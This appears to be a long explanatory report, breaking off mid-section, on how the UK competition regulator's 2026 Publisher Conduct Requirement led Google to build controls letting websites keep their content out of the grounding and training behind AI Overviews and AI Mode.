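# Google's decision to offer its UK-ordered AI search opt-out worldwide

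## Before October 2025: how Google's AI answers use websites, and why publishers could not refuse

On 3 June 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), issued its *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which obliges Google to let websites keep their content out of the AI features in its search engine. Google began testing a setting for this with some UK site owners the same day and promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* to offer it to site owners everywhere. The press reported the worldwide release on 31 August. How did one country's order lead to a change in every country, and how much of that change did the order require?

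The two features that matter most are AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews shows a summary written by a language model at the top of the results page for some queries. AI Mode is a separate mode of Search that answers longer questions and comparisons with a full written response and links. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and AI Mode about a year later, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. In June 2026 Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode.

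Both features depend on pages that other people write. The CMA calls anyone who makes content available on the web a publisher, so the term covers a plumber with a page of prices as well as a newspaper.

### One page's route into an AI answer

A small gardening magazine that depends on advertising revenue might publish on its website a guide to clearing weeds from a lawn without chemicals.

Google first finds pages with a crawler, a program that discovers pages by following links. Its main crawler for Search is Googlebot. After Googlebot fetches the lawn guide, Google processes the text and stores it in its index, the database from which Search answers queries. When somebody types a query, Google retrieves matching pages from the index and ranks them. The guide's ordinary listing has a title that links to the magazine and, usually, a snippet, which is a line or two of text from the page.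 The magazine earns money when a reader clicks through.

Grounding means retrieving web pages from the same index at the time of a query and using them to compose or support an AI answer. Suppose someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Google may run several related searches at once, a technique it calls query fan-out. PPC Land gives "remove weeds without chemicals" as one search the question could trigger. The guide ranks well for that search, so Google retrieves it along with other pages, and the model writes a summary from them with links to supporting sites. The reader may have the answer without visiting the magazine.

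Training uses the page to adjust the model itself. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the process in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which ruled on remedies in the US government's monopoly case against Google. In pre-training, developers expose a new model to very large amounts of text, which adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until they reflect what the text contains. Google draws some of the text for its Gemini models from a store of public pages that Googlebot has visited in the last few months. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then modifies the model further to give it particular abilities.

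AI Overviews runs on a custom version of Gemini, so Google can use the lawn guide at three points: when it pre-trains Gemini, when the Search team trains or fine-tunes its own version, and when Search generates a summary for a user's query (grounding). Only grounding can produce a link to the magazine. It is also the only use a publisher can undo, because a model keeps what it learned from a page in training, but grounding has to retrieve the page again for each summary.

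### What a website could block, and at what price

Google has long offered site owners settings that each block some of the ways it uses their pages. In January 2026, Google described these settings in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* as a range of controls that had evolved with the technology.

The oldest is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers may or may not fetch. A rule that blocks Googlebot stops Google from fetching text for both AI answers and ordinary search results. In August 2025, Google's guidance for site owners, *AI Features and Your Website*, nevertheless named robots.txt as the way to manage access, on the grounds that AI is "integral to how Search functions".

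A noindex tag in a page's code lets Googlebot read the page but keeps it out of search results, and therefore out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. The tag doesn't work if the site's robots.txt file blocks Googlebot from the page. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* explains that Googlebot has to crawl a page to find the tag.

The nosnippet tag was the closest publishers could come to refusing. It leaves the page in the results but removes the extract under the title and prevents Google from using the content as a direct input for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Judge Mehta's opinion does not mention this option and treats leaving Google's crawl altogether as the only way to stay out of AI Overviews. But Phiroze Parakh of Google had testified about nosnippet, and the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged it in its summary of the evidence, *Plaintiffs’ Remedies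 Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025).

Using nosnippet reduced a publisher's traffic, since a searcher who sees only a title has little reason to choose it. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) on the planned order cited Google research in which reducing the detail in listings, roughly to the level of nosnippet, cut traffic to publishers by 45%. At that rate, a lawn guide with 1,000 visits a month from Google would keep about 550. The figure needs some care because Google published it in February 2019, long before AI Overviews existed. It appeared in a blog post opposing parts of the EU's copyright directive, when Google had an interest in showing how valuable snippets were to publishers. The CMA also had internal Google data, which it kept confidential, and it thought nosnippet was likely to affect a page's ranking too.

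Two finer settings work the same way. A site can use max-snippet to limit how many characters Google may show and how many it may use as direct input for an AI answer. It can use data-nosnippet to mark passages that must not appear in a snippet. With either setting, a publisher gives up some of the description in its search listing in return for some protection. Neither overrides permission the publisher has given separately, for example by supplying the same facts in structured data, the machine-readable labels many sites add to recipes or products.

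Blocking Google-Extended did not hurt a site's standing in Google Search, but it did not protect the site's content there either. Google-Extended is a name that a site can list in robots.txt. It has no crawler of its own, and Googlebot and Google's other crawlers still fetch the page as before. According to Google's documentation of December 2024, it applied to the Gemini apps and to Vertex AI, Google's service for business developers. A site could use it to keep its pages out of the training of future Gemini models and out of grounding in those products. Google told site owners that Google-Extended was "not a method for managing how your content appears in Google Search", in a line quoted by Search Engine Journal.

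In the US case, Eli Collins of Google testified that the setting applied to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but did not restrict what the Search team could use to train a model for search. Liz Reid, the head of Search, confirmed that content from sites that had opted out could still appear in AI Overviews and be used to fine-tune Search models. By 2026 Google was telling site owners to use Google-Extended to control the training of those models as well. The CMA said publishers could not tell how far the setting applied outside Search.

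For the lawn guide, the choices before 2026 came to this:

| Setting | The guide in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The guide in ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Google has no fresh text to use | Likely to disappear |
| noindex | Absent | Absent |
| nosnippet | Not a direct input | Title and link remain, description goes |
| max-snippet of 50 characters | At most 50 characters as direct input | At most 50 characters of description |
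| data-nosnippet on one passage | The rest of the page stays available | Description cannot quote that passage |
| Google-Extended | No change | No change |

The magazine wanted to be absent from AI answers with no change to its ordinary search listing, but no row in the table offered that combination. To appear as a supporting link in an AI answer, a page had to be in Google's index and eligible for a snippet, and Google imposed no further technical requirement. An ordinary listing needs the same two properties to be worth having, so a site could make a page ineligible for AI answers only by damaging its listing. Even then, the site had to wait several days to several months for Google to recrawl the page and detect the changed tag.

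### The publishers' complaint and Google's reply

Publishers had let Google crawl their sites for its search index in exchange for readers. The News/Media Alliance (2025), a US trade association that represents thousands of digital publishers, described this exchange between publishers and search engines to Judge Mehta's court in May 2025. AI answers give publishers less in return, because Google uses pages it collected for search to write answers that can replace visits to their sites.

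Few publishers could respond by leaving Google Search. The CMA examined data from a set of news and press publishers and found that Google Search and the Discover feed together supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. Nick Turley of OpenAI, which competes with Google for users and content, testified that blocking Google's crawler would be "economically prohibitive" for most content providers.

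The complaint is therefore mainly about bargaining power. If an AI company without a search engine wants to use a newspaper's articles in its answers, the newspaper can refuse or ask for money. To refuse Google, the newspaper would have to give up much of its search traffic. So Google got material for its AI products on terms its competitors could not match, and publishers lost the only leverage they might have had in negotiating payment, which was the ability to withhold their work. Brooke Hartley Moy, who runs an AI start-up that works with publishers, told Bloomberg that retrieval-based answers do not exist without publishers, which is why she thought it so significant that Google had made this use of their work non-negotiable. The CMA thought readers could lose out too, because publishers who earn less from their work have less to invest in producing more.

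Publishers also had trouble measuring the effect. Search Console, Google's free service for managing and measuring a site's presence in Search, counted AI features only in its overall search totals. Google did not tell publishers how often their content appeared in AI Overviews, and its terms of service barred them from scraping its results pages to find out. According to PPC Land's chronology, a group of independent publishers complained to the EU's competition authorities on 30 June 2025, citing falling traffic and the lack of a workable opt-out.

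Google replied that these features send people to websites. In its guidance, it told site owners that AI Overviews led people to visit a wider range of sites, and that visitors who clicked from a results page with an AI Overview were more likely to spend longer on the site. Evidence in the US case gave this some support. An internal Google document said that a page gets more clicks when linked within an AI Overview than it would as an ordinary listing for the same query, and Reid testified that US search queries had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the feature was introduced.

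That can be true even if publishers as a group lose traffic, because a page linked in the summary may gain fewer clicks than the pages below it lose. The CMA reported that in a randomised experiment run by Google, searches that showed an AI Overview led to fewer clicks to publisher sites than the same kind of search without one. The CMA withheld the size of the fall as confidential. Judge Mehta also found some evidence that such features reduce users' interaction with ordinary results, and outside traffic studies suggest the same. The reply also doesn't address the complaint about choice, since a site owner who gained readers from AI Overviews would simply not use an opt-out.

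### The options Google listed in April 2024

Google had discussed such a choice internally a month before it launched AI Overviews. The evidence was a set of slides by Chetna Bindra, a product management executive at Google Search, which became an exhibit in the US case. Bloomberg Law's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search* (2025) carried the news on 19 May 2025, and NDTV ran the same Bloomberg report in full. Six months later Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) reproduced the central slide. It asked how granular the controls for publishers should be and gave six possibilities. (SGE, for Search Generative Experience, was the earlier name of AI Overviews.)

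1. Add no controls and change nothing. Dissatisfied publishers can leave the index.
2. Add no controls, but tell the public that nosnippet limits grounding as well as display.
3. Let publishers exclude sections of a page from indexing, training and display.
4. Let publishers keep content out of features that answer the query directly, without losing their ordinary snippets or ranking.
5. Let publishers keep content out of the display of SGE features, while Google still trains on it.
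6. Let publishers withhold content from grounding.

Bindra's presentation recommended the second option. Google appears to have adopted it, since its current documentation describes nosnippet in the same terms. The setting Google began testing in June 2026 covers roughly what the fifth and sixth options would have covered together.

The slides also covered what to tell publishers. Bloomberg reported that Google had drawn a "hard red line" requiring publishers who wanted to appear in Search to let their content feed its AI features. Google would "silently update" its documentation and make no public announcement. The Department of Justice quoted further advice from the same exhibit. Staff should not say that nosnippet opted a site out of training, because that would lead into the difference between training Gemini and training SGE. They also should not say that it opted a site out of grounding,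 "as this is evolving into a space for monetization". The quotation does not make clear whether Bindra meant monetisation by Google or by publishers.

A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the document was an early-stage list of options that did not reflect feasibility or actual decisions. The spokesperson may be right about feasibility, since an option can appear on a slide without engineers being able to build it cheaply. The claim about decisions is harder to accept because the outcome followed the recommendation so closely. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online creators, concluded, as most publishers would, that Google knew it had a range of options and chose the one that protected it best.

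Reid gave the technical defence in court on 6 May 2025. The government wanted Google to offer opt-outs model by model and product by product. She answered that several AI features on one results page can share a model, so if a publisher wanted to be in one feature but not another, Google would have to build and run a separate model for each. She said this would require heavy investment in chips and make it harder to keep answers fast. Her objection is strong against an opt-out that covers training, but much weaker against the fifth option, under which Google would have kept training on everything and only stopped displaying some of it.

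In his ruling of 2 September 2025, Judge Mehta accepted the publishers' account of their position and wrote that they were "caught between a rock and a hard place". He still refused the opt-out remedy, for two reasons. No publisher had testified, so he had no evidence on which to base it. The case also concerned Google's contracts with the companies that distribute its search engine, such as phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers, so a duty towards websites would not address the violation he had found. Danielle Coffey, the president of the News/Media Alliance, called the result "a no-win scenario" for publishers, who still had to give Google their content for its AI products to remain in Search.

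## October 2025 to May 2026: how the UK process led Google to build an opt-out

On 10 October 2025, five weeks after Judge Mehta refused the publishers an opt-out, the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status (SMS) in general search under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The designation gave the CMA the power to order an opt-out.

### A rule that needs no breach

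SMS is a legal status for a firm with large and lasting market power, and a strategically important position, in a digital activity linked to the UK. The CMA (2025) reported that Google handled more than 90% of general searches in the UK, and that over 200,000 UK firms had spent more than £10 billion on its search advertising in a year. The investigation began on 14 January 2025, according to the CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, and took nine months. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode because they are parts of Search, but it does not cover the Gemini assistant or Vertex AI.

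The status allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for one firm in the designated activity, but does not itself change how Google must treat publishers. Each requirement must serve at least one of the Act's three objectives (fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency) and belong to a closed list of permitted types. One type lets the CMA stop a firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its products alongside another. This type fit the publishers' complaint because the CMA counts publishers as users of Search, and Google had made a useful listing conditional on supplying content to its AI features.

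The CMA has to consult the public on a proposed requirement, consider the likely benefits to consumers, and show that the rule is proportionate. Under its guidance, a proportionate requirement meets four conditions:

1. It achieves its aim.
2. It is no more onerous than the aim requires.
3. If several measures would work equally well, it is the least onerous of them.
4. Its disadvantages are not out of proportion to the aim.

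Under ordinary competition law, the authority has to prove that a firm broke the law, and the remedy has to address that breach. This was part of the publishers' difficulty in the US case. The CMA did not have to find a violation. Its press release on the proposed rules said that a firm's SMS "does not imply that it has acted anti-competitively". The CMA could also send formal information requests to publishers, whose evidence Judge Mehta had lacked.

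A conduct requirement leaves the firm's market power largely intact. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) told the CMA that the regulator's whole package of proposed search rules would change UK market shares at most marginally. Publishers who opted out would still depend on Google for readers.

### From "exploring" to "developing"

Google's position moved in step with the CMA's procedure:

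| Date | The CMA | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 January 2026 | Gathers evidence for a proposal | Says privately that an opt-out from grounding is technically feasible |
| 28 January | Proposes the publisher requirement | Says publicly that it is "exploring" an opt-out |
| February | Holds roundtables; consultation closes on the 25th | Calls the opt-out a "huge engineering project", then "achievable" |
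| 18 March | Publishes the consultation responses | Says that it is "developing" an opt-out |
| By 3 June | Completes its decision | Accepts two further demands and expects to launch parts of the control in June |

In its January statement, Google said that new controls must not make Search "fragmented or confusing" for users and must be simple enough for site owners to use at scale. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance was "cautiously optimistic", according to MediaPost's *No View Vs. AI Overviews*, but wanted confirmation, and a full opt-out in the United States too.

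Sulina Connal, who manages Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, made the remark about engineering to publishers at a London conference on 11 February (the date is from PPC Land). Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* that the difficulty was letting publishers leave AI Overviews without affecting their place in search. Search Engine Roundtable carried a longer quotation, in which Connal mentioned publishers' steady requests for more control and "a set of proposals from the authority in the UK".

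Google had likewise warned the CMA of "massive complexity", because the control would have to work with the systems that crawl, index and serve pages. In its January consultation, the CMA was sceptical because it expected the control to work largely within Google's existing architecture, which already supported nosnippet. That is a strong point, since Google mainly had to add a way for sites to get the same protection while keeping the description in their ordinary listings. The work may still have been large, since it had to cover a vast index and features that keep changing. The CMA kept Google's estimate of the launch date confidential, so outsiders cannot compare it with Connal's description.

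Two weeks after her speech, Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) accepted the core of the proposal. The company said that an opt-out from grounding and a clearer description of Google-Extended were both achievable. It also argued that the CMA did not need to regulate attribution, because Google would have every incentive to credit its sources properly if dissatisfied publishers could opt out.

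Google (2026) wrote in a public post on 18 March that it was "developing further updates to our controls". It revised the post six days later, but MLex's *Google says it's working with UK competition watchdog on search changes* (2026) shows that the original version included this promise.

### What Google disputed

Google accepted the opt-out but disputed the CMA's account of the harm. It said the 37% figure for its share of news publishers' online referrals came from only 13 publishers and was calculated with serious errors. It also argued that visits to news sites had been falling for a decade as readers moved to social media, whereas AI Overviews reached the UK only in September 2024 and AI Mode in July 2025.

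A long decline shows that AI answers are not the only cause, but it cannot explain the fall in clicks in Google's own randomised experiment. Google's better reply to the experiment was that AI Overviews appear for a minority of queries, so the fall in clicks on those searches is weak evidence about total traffic. The CMA had acknowledged this limit in January. In its final decision, it judged that the benefits it had not quantified outweighed any overestimate in the 37%.

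Some publishers objected to the opt-out design. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, wanted Google to obtain express consent before using any content in its AI services. The CMA kept the opt-out, saying its rule addressed Google's market power and was separate from the government's continuing work on AI and copyright.

### Control over single pages

The CMA wanted publishers to be able to opt out by directory and by page. A directory-level control lets a site withdraw everything at once, or a whole section such as its paywalled articles. A page-level control suits sites where AI answers help some pages and hurt others. The gardening magazine might leave its list of garden shows available, because an AI answer could bring visitors, but withdraw its lawn guide, because people might read the summary instead of visiting. It might also withdraw a page on toxic weedkillers, because a mistake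 in the summary could hurt the magazine's reputation.

In February, Google called page-level opt-outs "disproportionate". It said that having to recrawl pages as publishers changed their minds would cost both sides money, and that users would get an inconsistent service. It also said that withdrawing a page would not fix inaccurate answers, because the model's responses vary even for the same query.

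Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association, a trade body, replied that Google could use a tag like the ones it already reads on individual pages. The CMA agreed that existing tags showed the idea could work, and said it had seen no evidence that page-level choices would require more crawling. Google's point about accuracy answered only part of the case for page-level choices, because a publisher might withdraw a page to protect its traffic or bargaining position even if every summary of it were correct.

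In later talks Google told the CMA that it could introduce page-level controls within Search if given nine months. It was worried about building to the wrong standard, because the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, was already working on a common way for sites to state their preferences about AI. Google still opposed any requirement that the controls be automatable, interoperable or fast-acting. The CMA allowed the nine months and committed to considering a change to this part of the rule if the industry adopted another standard.

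### Fine-tuning

The January proposal did not give publishers control over the fine-tuning of the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google had given the CMA two reasons to leave this out. First, it argued that fine-tuning does not create a substitute for a publisher's page, because it teaches a model how to process information, while the current facts in an answer come from grounding. Second, it said that Search uses fine-tuned models to interpret queries and rank results as well as to write answers. If a site withheld its content from such a model, Google might misjudge the site's relevance and rank it lower. Google might need duplicate models to avoid that, an argument close to Liz Reid's objection in the US court.

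Many publishers feared that Google would get round the opt-out by relying more on fine-tuning and less on grounding. They also wanted to bargain over a use of their work that Google evidently valued. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group argued that Google already used separate systems to write answers and rank pages.

Google's first argument is strongest for news, because a model trained on older text has no information about this morning's events. It is weaker for the lawn guide, whose advice will be as useful next year as it is now. The argument about ranking is more serious, since a publisher would gain little from an opt-out that reduced its traffic.

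Google later said it could keep content withheld through Google-Extended out of the fine-tuning of models used exclusively to generate AI answers in Search, but could not remove content those models had already absorbed. This weakens Google's earlier claim that separating generative from ranking models was a "false dichotomy", because it implies that some models do only one of the two jobs, though it leaves open what happens with a model that does both. Google also told the CMA that it did not expect to need an additional control to meet the obligation. The CMA then added fine-tuning to the rule, expecting the extra cost to be modest and any effect on ranking to be manageable.

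### Why the CMA rejected separate crawlers

Many publishers thought a setting run by Google was the wrong remedy and preferred crawler separation, under which Google would use different crawlers to collect pages for search and for AI. The gardening magazine could then allow the search crawler and block the AI one. The Shaping Competition in the Digital Age submission noted that several participants in a February roundtable had argued for this and questioned whether an opt-out would work. Palmieri and Hufnagel, in *Google's AI advantage*, called crawler separation the only path to a fair internet. They were writing for Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells tools for managing crawlers, so it had both relevant expertise and a commercial interest in the outcome.

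Supporters of separate crawlers wanted a control they could check. A site owner can see which crawler has visited and block it with outside tools, but cannot verify whether Google has respected a setting. Separate crawlers might also make it easier to sell access to content through online marketplaces.

Google called separation "an extreme structural remedy". It estimated that separation would directly cost it more than £150 million a year, and would cost website owners, hosts and delivery networks hundreds of millions more. Microsoft, a competitor in search, also told the CMA that separation would be disproportionate.

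The CMA first considered whether separate crawlers would protect publishers better than an opt-out, and concluded that the two remedies were comparably effective. Even with separate crawlers, Google could pass pages from its search crawler to its AI systems, so the CMA would have to monitor Google's internal use of pages under either remedy. The Act's proportionality test therefore gave the CMA reason to choose the less onerous option.

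The CMA made its own rough estimate of what the extra crawling would cost third parties. It based the volume on OpenAI's crawlers, which operated at about 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025. For an index of 100 million gigabytes, that is about 30 million additional gigabytes a month, which would cost roughly $43 million a year to transfer at $0.12 a gigabyte. After converting to pounds, discounting, and averaging over five years with no cost in the first, the CMA arrived at about £25 million a year, or £50 million if Google fetched twice as much. It estimated that Google would spend an additional £30 million to £45 million a year on electricity.

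Opponents pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA answered that these were too small to show what a second crawler would cost. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, Google's image crawler made 3.3%, and its other crawlers together made 4.3%. Some publishers said a second crawler would hardly affect their own servers, but the CMA replied that small costs per site become large when added up across Google's index.

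These figures are rough, since Google described its estimates as "directional only" and the CMA's calculations rest on broad assumptions. But a second system for crawling the whole web would probably still cost more than a new setting on the existing one. The finding that the two options would be equally effective is easier to challenge. The CMA had identified publishers' distrust of Google as a central problem, and in January it proposed an independent audit to reassure them. By June it had replaced the initial audit with an implementation plan and regular reports from Google. If separate crawlers would have earned more trust, the CMA needed to weigh that benefit against their cost, rather than reject them simply as a more expensive way to reach the same result.

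### How much UK pressure explains

Google announced that it was developing the opt-out eleven weeks before the UK issued its order, and the order's main duties did not take effect until December. If the UK process caused the change, it did so mainly because Google expected the rule. PPC Land (2026) wrote that the order "compelled the controls Google is beginning to test today", which is a slightly stronger claim than the dates support.

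There is good evidence that the UK process led Google to build the opt-out. Google had been evaluating finer controls since at least April 2024, but by January 2026 it had still not offered an opt-out. It first publicly mentioned one on the day of the CMA's proposal, in a post that named the CMA. The timing alone could mislead, since a company may hold back an announcement it already planned until it is most useful. More persuasively, Google resisted page-level control and limits on fine-tuning in February, then told the CMA that it could provide both. It made no similar move on separate settings for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which publishers wanted but the CMA did not require.

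The public record does not show when Google decided to build the basic opt-out, or whether it would have done so without the UK process. The CMA withheld passages about Google's internal work, and its cost assessment allowed for money that Google might already have spent exploring the options. The European Commission had opened its own investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025, the month before Google's first public statement. Google may have wanted one control that would satisfy both authorities, and publishers had been asking for one for some time. The UK process very probably determined the timetable and at least two features of the design, but the case that it was the only reason for the opt-out is much weaker.

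The CMA went ahead with the order despite Google's promise. In January it had reasoned that voluntary controls without compliance checks would not give publishers enough confidence. In June it cited Google's March announcement as evidence that the rule was unlikely to be very onerous, since Google was already building much of what the rule required.

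## June 2026: what the UK order requires and how far it reaches

The UK order's nine paragraphs fill about two pages of the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Paragraph 1 defines the terms, paragraph 2 sets a geographical limit, and the other seven list what Google must do. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain how the regulator interprets each paragraph. Google may depart from the notes if it can show that it still complies with the order, and it must report how far it has followed them.

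The order protects content that Google collects with Googlebot or any other crawler that does the same job for Search, so it can cover the use of that content in the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI, which are outside the SMS designation. The CMA was concerned that Google could use its position in search to compete against other AI companies, whichever product used the content.

### Controls over training and grounding

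Paragraph 3 obliges Google to give publishers effective controls to withhold their content from training and from grounding, both inside Search and outside it. The CMA counts fine-tuning as training. It expects Google to cover the four uses with two settings:

| Where Google uses the content | Training and fine-tuning | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| AI features in Search, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google-Extended | A new control, by directory and by page |
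| AI services outside Search, such as the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |

One setting, Google-Extended, controls three of the four uses. If the gardening magazine wants to keep its lawn guide out of model training, it must also give up any links the guide might have earned in the Gemini assistant. Many publishers had asked for a separate control over each use, partly so they could sell one and refuse another. Google objected that a publisher could then take traffic from grounded answers while refusing the training that makes AI products possible, and called this free-riding. But a publisher who permits grounding is already contributing something. The CMA still did not split the setting, because it had seen no evidence that this was necessary to address Google's advantage or publishers' confusion about what the setting did.

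Paragraph 4 requires Google to offer control by directory and by page, but only for grounding inside Search. The CMA moved this detail from the notes in the January draft into the order itself, where it is binding, and added that publishers must be able to withhold content "effectively and efficiently". Some publishers had wanted an explicit promise that the controls would be automatable and fast-acting. The final wording is vaguer, although a setting that made a newspaper enter 100,000 page addresses by hand would be hard to reconcile with it.

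Paragraph 5 requires Google to keep the controls up to date as its products change. The CMA expects Google to extend them to each new AI service during development, because training happens before release. It also expects Google to define the controls' scope with a general test instead of a list of products, so that new products are not left out. The test covers services that generate a substantial amount of output in response to queries and use content from Search to do so. On 19 May, two weeks before the order, Google announced that it would build AI agents and other new AI functions into Search. The CMA confirmed in its press release that the order applies to those changes.

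Google also may not get round a publisher's refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere, for example by knowingly paying another company to crawl a site that has opted out. The notes make an exception for open-source datasets whose compilers obtained the content legally. The Financial Times and several trade associations objected that the legality of some datasets Google uses is contested or unclear. The CMA answered that such datasets are available to anyone. This addresses the concern about Google's special advantage, because an AI company without a search engine could use the same dataset. It helps the gardening magazine less, whose lawn guide could still reach Google's models if someone else had lawfully copied it into a public collection.

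### What Google must tell publishers, and how it must credit them

Paragraph 6 requires Google to publish clear explanations of how it uses content for training and grounding, and of what each control does and does not cover. Google feared that it would have to reveal how its AI products work internally. In response, the CMA allowed it to omit commercial information whose disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate interests, as long as it tells the CMA what it has omitted and why. Google cannot withhold information solely because disclosing it might lead publishers to opt out. This condition matters because Google staff received advice in 2024 about what not to tell publishers.

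Paragraph 7 requires Google to give each publisher the figures missing from Search Console: the number of times its content appeared in AI features (impressions), the number of clicks that followed, and the percentage of impressions that led to a click. If the lawn guide appeared in AI answers 10,000 times in a month and received 150 clicks, the magazine would see a click-through rate of 1.5%. Google must also give publishers an easy way to identify these visits in their own analytics. The magazine could then check whether readers who come from AI answers stay longer, as Google had told site owners they did. The CMA chose this over a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more.

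The CMA kept to combined figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so Google does not have to report the two separately. Publishers had asked for separate figures more often than for any other metric, because people use the two features differently. Google replied that users increasingly move between them within one search, so separate counts would misrepresent what they do and be too volatile to compare over time.

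The figures also don't show how many readers a publisher would have had without the AI answer. The European Publishers Council and Guardian Media Group asked for this data, but the CMA did not add it. A publisher could not find the number by withdrawing a page either, because Google could still show an AI answer based on other sites above the page's ordinary listing.

Paragraph 8 concerns attribution, which matters to publishers who do not opt out. Google must take reasonable steps to credit their content clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach it. It may weigh this against the user's experience, the look of the page and the diversity of sources. The draft had required "sufficient" attribution, and its notes had referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said it would struggle to identify such sources and might show dozens of irrelevant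 ones. The CMA dropped both phrases. Many publishers had wanted something stricter, such as prominent links or a minimum standard. The attribution duty is probably the hardest of the duties to enforce, because Google can defend most choices about links as good design.

Google must also explain how it checks AI answers for accuracy, though it does not have to publish the results. The CMA removed a reference to accuracy metrics from the notes because it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services, and it thought publishing figures for Google alone could unfairly disadvantage the company. It also decided against a formal complaints process for wrong credits, because a material fraction of the several billion websites in the index might complain. Publishers unhappy with how Google credits a page can withdraw that page.

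### No penalty for opting out

Paragraph 9 forbids Google to stop publishers from using the controls or to penalise them for doing so. Without it, Google could have honoured a publisher's opt-out but, for example, ranked its pages lower in ordinary results.

The CMA reads this as a rule about Google's purpose. Google must not keep or introduce a ranking signal in order to push down sites that opt out, or change how their listings look in order to reduce clicks. A site that opts out should keep its snippets, which it would lose by using nosnippet. But the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on its ranking system. A publisher whose traffic falls after it opts out will struggle to tell whether Google intended the drop, and will probably need the CMA, which can demand internal documents, to find out.

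Google may still promote the benefits of staying in and negotiate with publishers over their use of the controls. It could therefore pay a publisher to stay in, but the order does not require it to pay anyone.

The order also does not limit how much of the results page Google can give to AI answers. According to the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*, a few publishers argued that if these features took up more and more of the page, opting out of them would amount to opting out of Search. The CMA told participants it intended to wait 12 months after imposing the order before deciding on further action. It set no such interval in its final decision, but promised to watch Google's changes to Search and to work on further measures for a fair exchange of value if publishers needed them.

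### Dates, reports and penalties

Google had six months to comply with most of the order and nine months for page-level control:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | Google's written compliance plan is due |
| 3 December 2026 | All duties except page-level control take effect |
| 3 January 2027 | Google's first compliance report is due |
| 3 March 2027 | The duty to offer page-level control takes effect |
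| 3 July 2027 | The second report is due, with annual reports after that |
| 10 October 2030 | The order expires unless the CMA changes or revokes it first |

The Financial Times, the News/Media Alliance and the UK's News Media Association thought six months was too long, since Google could build on existing systems. The CMA kept the period but expected Google to release parts of the control earlier. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the order's official web page, was last updated on 4 August and lists no change to the text. The 2030 date is when Google's SMS designation ends, but the CMA can carry the order over if it designates Google again.

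The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) sets out what the compliance reports must contain. Google has to describe each control and explain how it has tested them, and how it has avoided penalising publishers or getting withheld content from other sources. It must also report how much publishers use the controls, for example how many have opted out and how many pages they have withdrawn. The reports must summarise the concerns other parties have raised, and a nominated officer at Google has to declare that they have taken reasonable steps to make sure each report is complete and accurate.

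The first report will contain little evidence of how the order works in practice, because it covers 3 June to 3 December 2026 and the duties are in force only on the last day of that period. Outsiders will not see the report straight away, because the CMA will first issue a further notice specifying what Google must publish. The first report to cover a substantial period under the order is due in July 2027.

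If Google breaches the order without a reasonable excuse, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* allows the CMA to fine it up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover, even though the order mainly concerns output in one country. This fine must be a fixed amount. The CMA can impose daily fines of up to 5% of daily turnover if Google then breaks a follow-up obligation, such as an enforcement order to remedy the breach or a commitment Google has given the CMA. The CMA can also ask a court to make Google meet such an obligation, but the Act does not give it that option for the original conduct requirement.

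Google has a further defence, the countervailing benefits exemption. The CMA's *Digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024) explains that the CMA must close an investigation if Google's conduct meets the Act's criteria and benefits users more than it harms competition. Google might use this defence if, for instance, a control made AI answers noticeably worse.

The penalties for failing to report properly are smaller. A company risks a fixed fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover, as well as daily fines. The nominated officer can personally face a fixed fine of up to £30,000 and daily fines of up to £15,000 if they fail, without reasonable excuse, to prevent the breach.

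Publishers and others who suffer loss because Google breaches the order can sue for damages or seek an injunction without waiting for the CMA to act. If the CMA has already made a final decision that Google broke the order, the court has to accept it. The Act gives this right to "any other person" affected, which appears to include publishers in other countries.

### Which publishers and which readers

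The CMA can regulate Google even though the company is American. *Part 1 Digital Markets* of the Act applies to persons outside the UK, as long as the regulated activity has a link to the country, such as a significant number of UK users. The CMA still had to decide which publishers the order would protect and which readers' AI answers it would cover.

The January draft defined a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web to people in the UK who use Google Search. That covered almost any public website, including an American gardening site that a reader in Leeds could find through Google. The draft did not make clear that publishers' rights applied only to answers shown in the UK. Google warned that the rule could cover the use of foreign publishers' content in answers to users outside the UK. The News Media Association and the Publishers Association, both UK trade bodies,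 also asked for clarification.

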